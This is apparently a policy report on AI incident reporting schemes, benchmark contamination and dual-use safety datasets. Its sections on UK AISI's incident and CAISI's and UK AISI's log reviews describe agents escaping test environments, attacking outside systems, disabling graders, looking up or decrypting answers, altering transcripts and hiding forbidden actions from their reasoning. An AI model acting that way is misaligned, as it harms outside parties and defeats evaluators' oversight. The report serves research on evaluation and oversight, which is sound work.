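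Neither archive needs a company's cooperation. But journalists prefer unusual stories, so a fake video of a film star will probably make the news, while a program that underpays 300 benefit claimants by a few pounds a week may not. Press reports also rarely include the model's version, its instructions or a log of what it did, so the cause is often impossible to work out.

A government would gain little by building a third archive of AI incidents. A grant to an existing one would probably do more good. The recent troubles of the main US catalogues of software flaws suggest that such archives depend on steady funding. The operators of a private archive can also record the government's own failures without its permission.

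### What US agencies ask companies to volunteer

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. That October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. (The NSA is the US electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

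An agent can cause a control incident by breaching limits that its operator stated or merely implied. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

If a company tells an agent to sort its photo archive and the agent gives itself access to the payroll files, that is a control incident. If an engineer notices the attempt and stops it in time, it is a near miss. If an outsider hid an instruction in a photo caption telling the agent to open the files, the agencies would count the action as instructed, so it would not make the event a control incident.

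The agencies describe control incidents inconsistently. NSA (2026) describes them in its press release as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the practices also cover actions that affect no outside party. A company that read only the release might leave out every incident it had contained, and those incidents are useful because they show which safeguards worked.

Under the practices, companies should decide in advance what counts as an incident, score severity, open a channel for reports from outsiders, and keep the evidence. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. A company could notify the government without telling the public, or the reverse, because these are separate steps. The agencies leave severity scores for future work, so for now one company might call an incident "serious" that another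 would call "minor".

Voluntary reports will also miss whatever companies fail to notice. Johnson says many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. A company that reports no incidents may therefore have safe agents or poor monitoring.

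NIST sought outside views at a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the resulting report, IR 8621, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Participants discussed gaps in preparedness and who should be responsible for what. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, work on evidence collection and information sharing, and clarify the duties of developers, deployers and users.

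When it is unclear who must report an AI incident, the count of incidents can easily be wrong. Suppose a software firm builds a bank's chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot gives customers the wrong mortgage rate. All three companies might report it, or each might assume another had, leaving the archive with three records or none. A shared reference number for each incident would solve the problem of duplicates, and a rule making one company responsible for reporting would solve both duplicates and missing reports.

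Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, two activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help them learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. A company's engineers will probably be franker when sharing information, because the legal department is likely to review a formal notification first.

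### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help choose whom to hire, to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure.

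The reports will go to national authorities, though the AI Office will receive some directly, for instance when the same company makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which introduces draft guidance and a reporting template, gives the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building trust. The duty to report was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start in December 2027 for most such systems and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

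The rules will cover systems already on the market in December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them. A hiring program that a private employer bought in 2026 could therefore discriminate against applicants in 2028 without anyone having to report it under Article 73.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers any loss of control of a model, theft of its weights or tampering with them that causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer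 to get around controls also counts if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

| Scheme | Who receives reports | What the public sees | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Private editors, mostly through the news | Every record | More than 1,200 by the end of 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news | Every entry | Often several hundred a month |
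| US practices of October 2026 | The federal government, if the company chooses | Whatever the company chooses | No published total |
| EU Article 73 | National authorities or the AI Office | No general duty to publish reports | None, because the duty has not started |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary | First summary due in 2027 |

The California and EU laws would probably miss most incidents like those of summer 2026. Suppose an agent under test breaks into a stranger's server and copies a file. Under the US practices, this is a control incident. In California it would probably not qualify, because it involved no injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer. In the EU, it would depend on whether the system was high-risk and the harm serious. Lawmakers could fix this by including unauthorised access to outside systems in their definitions.

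Legal duties can also take years to take effect. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA still had to write the detailed rule, and SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that the agency expected to finish within about two months. In November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Agencies that want records soon will therefore need an interim voluntary scheme.

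A very short deadline can also make incident reports less accurate. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on rules in aviation, nuclear power and sensitive biological research to propose that developers quickly notify a government agency, which helps contain the incident, and then strengthen their defences. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* gives the deadline as 24 hours. That makes sense in an emergency, but companies will often get the cause wrong in a report written in a day. An archive should therefore ask for a second report some weeks later and keep both.

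### UK AISI's report on its own tests

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, gives a detailed account of a hacking exercise that the institute itself ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

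The report is unusually useful because it gives the number of runs for the two models involved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Without the run counts, a reader couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 behaved worse or had run more often. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

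These percentages need care because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material left by earlier agents, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity. UK AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The 21% alone might lead a reader to think that the commercial product attacks strangers in a fifth of its sessions.

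UK AISI also published its own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The institute had not specifically told agents to leave real people alone, and it had no live monitoring designed for the test. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A company reporting the same incident might have left out the three-day delay in detection.

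Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, the software platform involved, about the incident and contacted others affected. It has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun adding live monitoring and started checking past tests for similar behaviour. It also plans to have METR review the incident. This review is important because UK AISI designed the test, investigated the incident and wrote the report itself.

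An agency can disclose its AI incidents more easily than a company, which has a share price to protect and may face lawsuits. Governments could therefore start by publishing records of their own incidents in a standard form. These records would be useful straight away, and companies could see what they were being asked to do.

### Why forty reports can be better than ten

Since 2021, America's road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, and it publishes the data. Its first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving cars with driver assistance over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90.

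These figures do not show that Tesla's system was more dangerous. NHTSA warned that it did not know how many cars had each system or how far people had driven with it. Tesla's cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often learned of a crash only when a customer complained. Some of Tesla's high total therefore reflected better monitoring, and ranking companies by their raw totals would have made Tesla look worse because of it.

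AI incident counts can mislead without usage figures. Suppose one assistant produces 40 reports in 400 million sessions and another produces 10 in 10 million. The first has four times as many reports, but the second has ten times the rate, at 1 report per million sessions compared with 0.1. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Allowing for random variation, the true rates would probably be between 0.07 and 0.14 per million sessions for the first and between 0.5 and 1.8 for the second.

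Even these rates are misleading if the sessions differ in length. If the first assistant's sessions are one-minute chats, people used it for about 6.7 million hours, with six incidents per million hours. If the second is an agent that works for ten hours at a time, it ran for 100 million hours, with 0.1 incidents per million. By this measure, the second assistant is 60 times safer. Neither the rate per session nor the rate per hour is right for every purpose, so an archive should record both the number of sessions and their total length.

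Trends in incident counts also need to be adjusted for how many people use AI. New records in the AI Incident Database rose by 56% from 2023 to 2024, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. The comparison is rough because the database covers many other kinds of AI, but incidents per user could have fallen while the total rose.

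A public agency can improve on news archives by asking companies for usage figures. Companies may regard these figures as trade secrets, and anyone could calculate them by dividing the exact incident count by the exact incident rate. To prevent this, the agency could publish the rate in broad bands. It should also ask what share of sessions each company monitors, because a company that checks 1% of its sessions will miss most of its incidents.

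### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, and that airline had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

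Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may phone for more detail, then they remove names and other identifying facts. They send warnings about urgent hazards and add many of the anonymised reports to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

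NASA has received more than two million reports this way. It warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is, since people choose whether to report. The scheme still serves its main purpose, because one good description of a confusing runway sign is enough to get the sign changed.

The FAA can encourage pilots to report incidents by waiving licence penalties. An AI version of this system would have less to waive, because no US agency licenses AI developers. Congress could instead bar lawyers from using the reports in court, but that would be fair to victims only if they could still obtain the underlying logs and other evidence.

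Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and a few technical details could identify the company. A NASA-style scheme would therefore suit the many hospitals, schools and businesses that use AI better than the companies that build the largest models. Employees of these developers need other protection. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends EU whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it lets anyone complain to a national authority.

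An agency should decide whether to publish an incident mainly by how much harm it did. If a hospital's AI system suggests the wrong dose and a nurse notices in time, confidentiality does little harm and makes the hospital more likely to report the mistake. The agency can publish the lesson without naming the hospital. If patients die, their families and other hospitals have a strong claim to know which product was involved, and reporting should be compulsory. The agency may still need to delay details of a security flaw until the developer has fixed it.

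The body that collects confidential reports should not also impose fines. In the United States, NIST would be a natural choice because it is not a regulator. Serious cases might need a separate investigator. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes a 2021 workshop on creating an investigator for cyberattacks modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

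### Turning an incident into a test case

An incident record can prevent harm just by warning people, but it is more useful to developers if they can test whether their own models would make the same mistake. Suppose a travel agent's AI system finds that a hotel is full and cancels a stranger's reservation to make room for the agent's client. To test other models on this case, developers need the system's instructions, the tools it had, the model's version and a log of its actions. The AI Incident Database's short summaries seldom contain all this, so agencies that collect reports should ask for it.

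A test writer would then build an imitation booking system with invented guests and ask the model to book a room in a full hotel. The model passes if it reports the hotel is full or suggests another date. It fails if any other guest's reservation has changed, which a simple program can check. The writer should add a case where a client asks to cancel their own booking. Otherwise, a model that never cancels anything would get a perfect score.

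The test also has to recreate the circumstances that caused the failure. If the mistake happens once in a million ordinary sessions, 1,000 ordinary sessions would have only a 0.1% chance of producing it. Simulating a full hotel makes the failure more likely, and repeating the test many times shows how often it happens. The result is a failure rate for full hotels, not for everyday use.

The test's writer should run it on the model that caused the incident. If that model passes every time, the test probably leaves out something important, such as an instruction to get a room at any cost.

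UK AISI's incident could become a test in the same way. The institute suspects that a seemingly impossible task encouraged the agents to break the rules, but it notes that some did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Researchers could give a model 50 solvable tasks and 50 impossible ones on a closed network with simulated people. If the model broke the rules in 15 of the impossible tasks and two of the solvable ones, the result would support the institute's suspicion. If the numbers were similar, the researchers would have to look for another cause.

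## How do shared tests get contaminated?

A shared test, including one built from an incident, no longer measures a model's ability if the model gets information about the answers instead of having to work them out itself.

A shared test can become contaminated in four ways. Developers collect training text from the web in bulk, and test questions can end up in it by accident. A model with internet access can look up the answers during the test. A developer can submit dozens of versions of a model to a leaderboard, which ranks models by score, and keep whichever version does best. Or a developer can deliberately train a model on the test to impress customers.

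Exploiting a faulty grader is different from contamination. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that shows an error message whenever an invoice is negative, and an automatic check confirms only that the message no longer appears. If the agent copies the official repair from the internet, that is contamination. If it deletes the line that prints the message without fixing the fault, it has fooled the grader without learning anything about the answer. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish the two because they need different remedies. Hiding the questions doesn't help if the grader accepts bad work, and even a perfect grader can't distinguish a copied answer from an original one.

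### How memorised answers change a score

Suppose a model could answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, but it has memorised a fifth of the questions and gets 95% of those right. On a 100-question test, it correctly answers 19 of the 20 memorised questions and 32 of the other 80, so it scores 51%.

The usual margin of error accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for a model having already seen some of them. If contamination raised a model's score from 40% to 51% on a 500-question test, the 95% confidence interval would be about 47% to 55%, which excludes the true figure of 40%.

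A tester can measure the inflation by writing new questions that are equally hard and comparing the scores. Researchers did this in 2024 for a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by up to 8%, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). Matching the difficulty is hard, though, and slightly harder questions would produce the same drop in a model that had memorised nothing.

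Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a dangerous-capability evaluation, but safer than it is in a refusal test, which measures how often a model turns down harmful requests. For example, if half of a refusal test's prompts leak and a developer trains its model to refuse all of them, a model that refuses 70% of other harmful requests will score 85%. A customer who trusts that score would expect 150 harmful replies to 1,000 new harmful requests but would get 300.

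The error in a refusal test is usually worse because it gives false reassurance, which tends to lead to a release, while a false alarm tends to lead to more testing. But false alarms can also do harm, since an agency might spend months on an uplift study of a model that had only memorised the quiz, or press a developer to restrict a useful product.

### Lucky winners on a hidden leaderboard

A leaderboard can mislead people even if nobody outside the agency ever sees a question. Suppose 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, take a hidden test of 500 questions. Their scores will still differ, because some models will happen to do better on these particular questions. The standard deviation of a score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500, or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the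 mean. The winner will therefore score about 5.6 points above its true accuracy, and would probably score about 50% on a new set of questions.

Now suppose all 100 entries come from one developer, which makes a small change after each result and keeps the changes that seem to help. It could announce a gain of five or six points without having improved its model. This false gain would be smaller if the entries were near copies, because they would mostly get the same questions right, and larger if some changes really improved the model's performance on this test only.

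Organisers can reduce the problem by limiting entries or adding questions. With ten entries instead of 100, the amount luck is expected to add to the winner's score falls to about 3.4 points. With 100 entries and 2,000 questions, it falls to 2.8. A cheaper method than writing more questions is to score every entry on one half of the questions and use the other half only once, for the final ranking.

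Testers make the same mistake when they tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score. The International Network calls this mistake one of the most common and consequential in this work.

### When agents look up the answers

Agents that search the web while taking a test often find the test online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent found a page containing the answer. On most of those questions, its accuracy was about 98%.

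The effect on total scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 questions. The agent scored 24.8% on that whole set and 20.8% on the 77 questions where its searches returned no suspicious web address. With so few questions, a four-point gap could easily be chance. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without suspicious results (90.2%) than on the whole set (87.3%), presumably because it searches longer when a question is hard, which makes suspicious results more likely.

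Wang and colleagues also say that the agent reached over 95% accuracy once it had found an answer, however difficult the test. But their own figure for MedXpertQA was 73%, though from only 22 questions. An agent may find the right page and still misread or distrust it.

A coding agent may be able to find a test's answers without the internet. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Researchers found that in 24.4% of its runs, the model had read the project's stored history, which included the official fix. The corrected score was 76.2%, according to *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*. It fell by only about five points, presumably because the model could have fixed most of those bugs anyway. The share of runs in which a model cheats is therefore a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

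### What CAISI and UK AISI found in their logs

In late 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its past tests for cheating, using language models to flag suspicious runs and people to confirm them. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman give the share of logs in which a model succeeded by cheating. The figures are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What models did | Type of problem | Share of logs |
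|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | Contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Faulty grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (software flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | Faulty grader | 4.8% |

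Faulty grading was the larger problem in these logs. Contamination barely changed the averages across models, but the cases were concentrated in a few models. Five models each attempted 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI found that both successful lookups came from o3 and all five cases of fooling the grader came from o4-mini, which is 1% of o4-mini's tasks. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by searching online, and they were among the most capable models in the review.

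CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. Turning off internet access would not have prevented this kind of contamination.

UK AISI published a similar study in July 2026. It ran hacking exercises 475 times with each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and used a language model to flag attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

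These rates count attempts, whereas the much lower rates in CAISI's table count successes. CAISI also saw many failed attempts. For example, every model it tested on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one task, and none succeeded.

Only some of the behaviour described in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* could have contaminated a score. Some models searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software to see if it would reveal them, and would have obtained answers if they had succeeded. Other models attacked computers outside the exercise, which breaks the rules but need not reveal any answers. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that as far as it knows no undetected cheating has inflated them. This is reassuring about the cheating methods UK AISI knows of, but nobody can count the cases its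 reviewers missed.

Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete evidence. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87%. Testers therefore have to examine what a model did, and UK AISI warns that this work delays results and can make an evaluation unusable.

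An easier way to check for cheating is to use tasks that nobody can solve honestly. CAISI's *Background*, a summary of earlier findings, describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. An honest model should score zero on these, but some leading models cheated in most cases. An agency could mix a few such tasks into a shared test, though they would show only whether a model cheats when it has no other way to pass.

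### Can anyone detect contamination afterwards?

Statistical methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a test are not yet good enough to certify the model's score. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three such methods on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

The best of the three compares how well the model predicts the suspect questions with how well it predicts similar questions that can't have been in its training data. In one trial, with models whose training data is public, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. But the two sets of questions must match closely. If they differ in style or subject, the method can wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the suspect questions.

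Another method uses artificial text for the comparison, and was right in only 12 of the 32 cases. The remaining method, CoDeC, shows the model an example from the dataset and checks whether this makes it more confident about the next one. A model that has already learned the dataset should gain little confidence. CoDeC reported training in all 32 cases, but training had happened in only 16.

An agency that holds back some of its questions already has the comparison set that the best method for detecting contamination requires. If it releases 1,500 questions and keeps another 1,500 from the same writers, it can later compare a model's results on the two sets. It would also need the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Developers of closed models may not offer these to the public but could offer them to a government tester.

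Deliberate training on test questions is harder to catch. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines models that write out their working before they answer. Training an advanced model of this kind on test questions with worked solutions left little that existing methods could detect. In models at an earlier stage of development, further training by trial and error hid the evidence of contamination.

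OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some of the benchmark's tasks, every leading model tested could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details of the problem. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks in training. But a model that can't recite the repair may still have learned from it how to solve the task.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what went into the training data are more reliable than statistical tests. An agency could ask developers to search those records as a condition of testing. It would still have to trust the search or send someone to repeat it.

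### Canary strings and private questions

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test creators put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers run the search and people who copy the questions also copy the string. Someone who discusses a question in a blog post will probably leave the string out.

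*Reasons to care about canary strings* names five models that can reproduce a canary string, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and doubts that the strings have worked. It also reports that Google uses other methods instead of filtering on the strings. That may be a reasonable choice, because a filter that looks for the test questions also catches copies without the string. A model that can reproduce the string may not have trained on the test, since the string also appears in articles about canary strings.

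Filters that look for matching text miss reworded questions. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model's score to the level of GPT-4. None of these measures will stop a developer that wants to train on the test, and a canary string makes the files easier to find.

Withholding the test questions gives better protection, because developers can't train on questions they don't have. MLCommons does this with AILuminate's official prompts, and NIST goes further in AITE by keeping all the test data on its own systems. But a model may still have been trained on the material the questions came from. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test based on published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports are on the web, so a model can answer by drawing on what it learned from them.

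Later events can spoil private questions too. Suppose a test question requires a model to identify which gene is likely to cause a disease, given the evidence available in 2020. If scientists found the gene before the model's training ended, the question tests memory rather than prediction.

Whether this matters depends on what the agency wants to know. A model that has memorized virology papers could supply a novice with facts from them, so its score is correct if that is the agency's concern. The same score exaggerates the danger if the agency is worried that a model could solve a problem no paper has solved. Outsiders can't read a private test's questions and judge for themselves, so the agency should state which of these abilities the test measures.

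### New questions and blocked websites

Questions that are newer than a model's training data avoid most accidental leaks. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, uses competitions released in late October 2025 or later, includes only models whose training data ends before then, and turns off internet access during the test. This works well for one generation of models, but later models may have been trained on material about the competitions. The organisers then have to find new competitions or accept that the comparison with older models is no longer fair. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly says that refreshed tests need constant maintenance because a clean test may later end up in training data.

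Generating variations of existing questions by computer takes less work than writing new ones. In a hacking exercise, a program can change the passwords and hidden text each time, so that an answer posted last year no longer works. A posted walkthrough would still help, because the method is the same. In arithmetic problems, a program can change the names and numbers. Angulo and colleagues suggest reporting scores on both the original and the altered items. A gap too large for chance suggests that the model has learned a familiar pattern rather than the skill. Generating variations saves less work in biology, where changing one detail may change the right answer in a way that only an expert would notice.

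Blocking internet access stops most lookups. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its coding tests will run fully offline, while agents in hacking tests may install software and visit approved websites. A total ban would make hacking tests less realistic, since people who break into computers use the internet to read manuals. UK AISI left access on in its summer 2026 exercise to test models in the conditions a capable human attacker would have. An agency could run a test both offline and online. If a model passes 30 of 100 tasks offline and 45 online, reviewers need only read the transcripts of the tasks it passed only online to see how often it used documentation and how often it copied answers.

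Encrypting the answers is weak protection if the key is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model worked out which test it was taking, found the key in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models in a hacking test escaped from their isolated computer, and Angulo and colleagues report that investigators found altered transcripts. An evaluator who suspects an escape therefore needs network records that the model can't reach.

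Written rules help prevent misunderstandings about what models may do during a test. CAISI found that its old prompts had failed to prohibit looking up Cybench answers, and had forbidden some research that any human expert would do. It rewrote the prompts, which also reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews. But as the UK results show, a written rule can't guarantee that a score is valid, because the model taking the test may not follow it.

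NIST's main guidance on these choices is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, published as a draft in January 2026 for voluntary use by technical staff who test AI systems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft treats the decision about internet access as particularly consequential because of the risk of contamination. The draft also recommends that testers report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Comments closed in March, but the announcements on NIST's CAISI page in early December did not include a final version.

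Guidance of this kind matters for shared tests because the owner of a test can't guarantee the scores that others get with it. If two laboratories run the same clean questions, one offline and one with open internet access, the second may get a contaminated score while the first does not. Angulo and colleagues therefore want each published score to come with a short form on how the tester controlled contamination, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. For their study, reviewers checked 41 documents that report or discuss AI test results against a list of five kinds of contamination, and no document addressed all five. The reviewers often disagreed, so the finding is rough, but it suggests that readers seldom get enough information to judge whether a score is contaminated.

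### Checking a test that nobody can see

Secrecy protects a test's scores, but it also stops outsiders from finding its errors. SWE-bench Verified shows how many errors a test can have. OpenAI released it in 2024 as an improved version of an earlier public benchmark, after trying to remove impossible tasks. OpenAI later audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

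Errors like these also give contaminated models an advantage. If a test demands a detail that the instructions never mention, a model that solves the problem as described may fail, while one that has seen the official fix can include the detail. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the problems were more likely to pass.

Anyone can find such faults in a public benchmark. SWE-bench's organisers publish transcripts of the runs on their leaderboard. CAISI notes that after users discovered that agents could read the official fixes in a project's history, other people could use those transcripts to assess how much this had affected the ranking. Only the owner can check a private test for faults, so outsiders could not know how many of FrontierMath's hardest problems were wrong until Epoch AI corrected them.

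As a compromise, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. Suppose an agency releases 50 of 500 tasks. If 10% of the 500 are faulty, the sample will contain about five faulty tasks on average, and there is a better than 99% chance that it contains at least one. If only 2% are faulty, there is about a 35% chance that it contains none. A sample can therefore reveal a badly made test, but it is a poor way to find the last few mistakes. The agency should choose the tasks at random, since otherwise it could publish the ones it had checked most carefully.

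Agencies face a similar choice about whether to publish official solutions. CAISI's automated reviewers were better at spotting cheating when they could compare what the model did with the intended solution. But if an agency posts its solutions online, future models may train on them or find them during a test. CAISI suggests sharing them only on request.

The 50 released tasks should no longer count towards the score, because developers can now train on them. The agency can still use them to check for contamination. If a later model passes 70% of the released tasks but only 50% of the 450 hidden ones, the gap is unlikely to be chance, and the agency has good reason to ask the developer what was in the training data.

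## Can a safety dataset leak dangerous knowledge?

Publishing a sample of a test's questions lets outsiders check them. If the test is about weapons, though, some readers could learn from the sample how to do harm.

Suppose a bakery writes a 50-question quiz to find out which job applicants can already make its secret croissants. One question asks how long the dough should rest after the second fold. An applicant who had never thought about resting the dough learns from the question that it matters, and the answer key gives the time. No single question contains the recipe, but someone who read all 50 in order could probably work out most of it.

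Test questions about weapons can leak knowledge in the same three ways. With AI there is also a fourth, because a developer can use a dataset to train a model as well as test it. A few hundred short questions would teach a large model very little. Worked solutions would teach it more, as would software that scores attempts automatically, since a model can practise against it thousands of times. A network built to test a model's hacking skills is therefore also well suited to training a model to hack.

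Biology provides some direct evidence that hazardous data produces hazardous abilities. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with Evo 2, an open model of DNA. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model made poor predictions about human viruses. After researchers trained it further on human viruses, it made better predictions about ones it had not seen, and about which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. To test this last ability, an agency would need real measurements of such variants as its answer key, and the same measurements would make good training data.

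An agency can recover from contamination by writing new questions, but it can't undo a leak of dangerous knowledge. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), high-risk biological data can't be recalled once it is on the open web. The usual example is the 1918 influenza virus. Scientists published its full genome in 2005 and then reconstructed the virus. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* calls this a landmark case of open data creating such a risk.

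### WMDP and the questions next door

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is the best-known attempt to publish a test of hazardous knowledge without revealing that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, which academics and consultants wrote for more than $200,000, or about $50 per question. The set in use now is smaller, with about 3,670 questions listed in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses WMDP to test ways of making models forget.

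The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Some cover precursors, which a person would have to learn first. Others cover a less sensitive topic in the same field, or one component of a larger whole. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a way to spread and a trigger, and a question can cover one without the other.

The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain technical information to foreigners.

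Checking questions one by one can miss harm that comes from combining them. Li and colleagues argue that some of the riskier biology topics consist mainly of facts an unskilled person could easily find online. That limits the danger, but a collection arranged by the stages of an attack could still save such a person some searching. The team also gathered the scientific papers behind its biology questions to make models forget what they contain, but someone else could use the same papers to teach a model that material.

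Filtering out the most sensitive questions could also make the test less valid. To check this, Li and colleagues privately tested two models on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the published questions, before and after being trained to forget hazardous knowledge. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the same project produced both sets and, with 122 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. It suggests that the published questions are a fair substitute for the withheld ones, but it doesn't show that either set predicts who could build a weapon.

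### A virology test with restricted distribution

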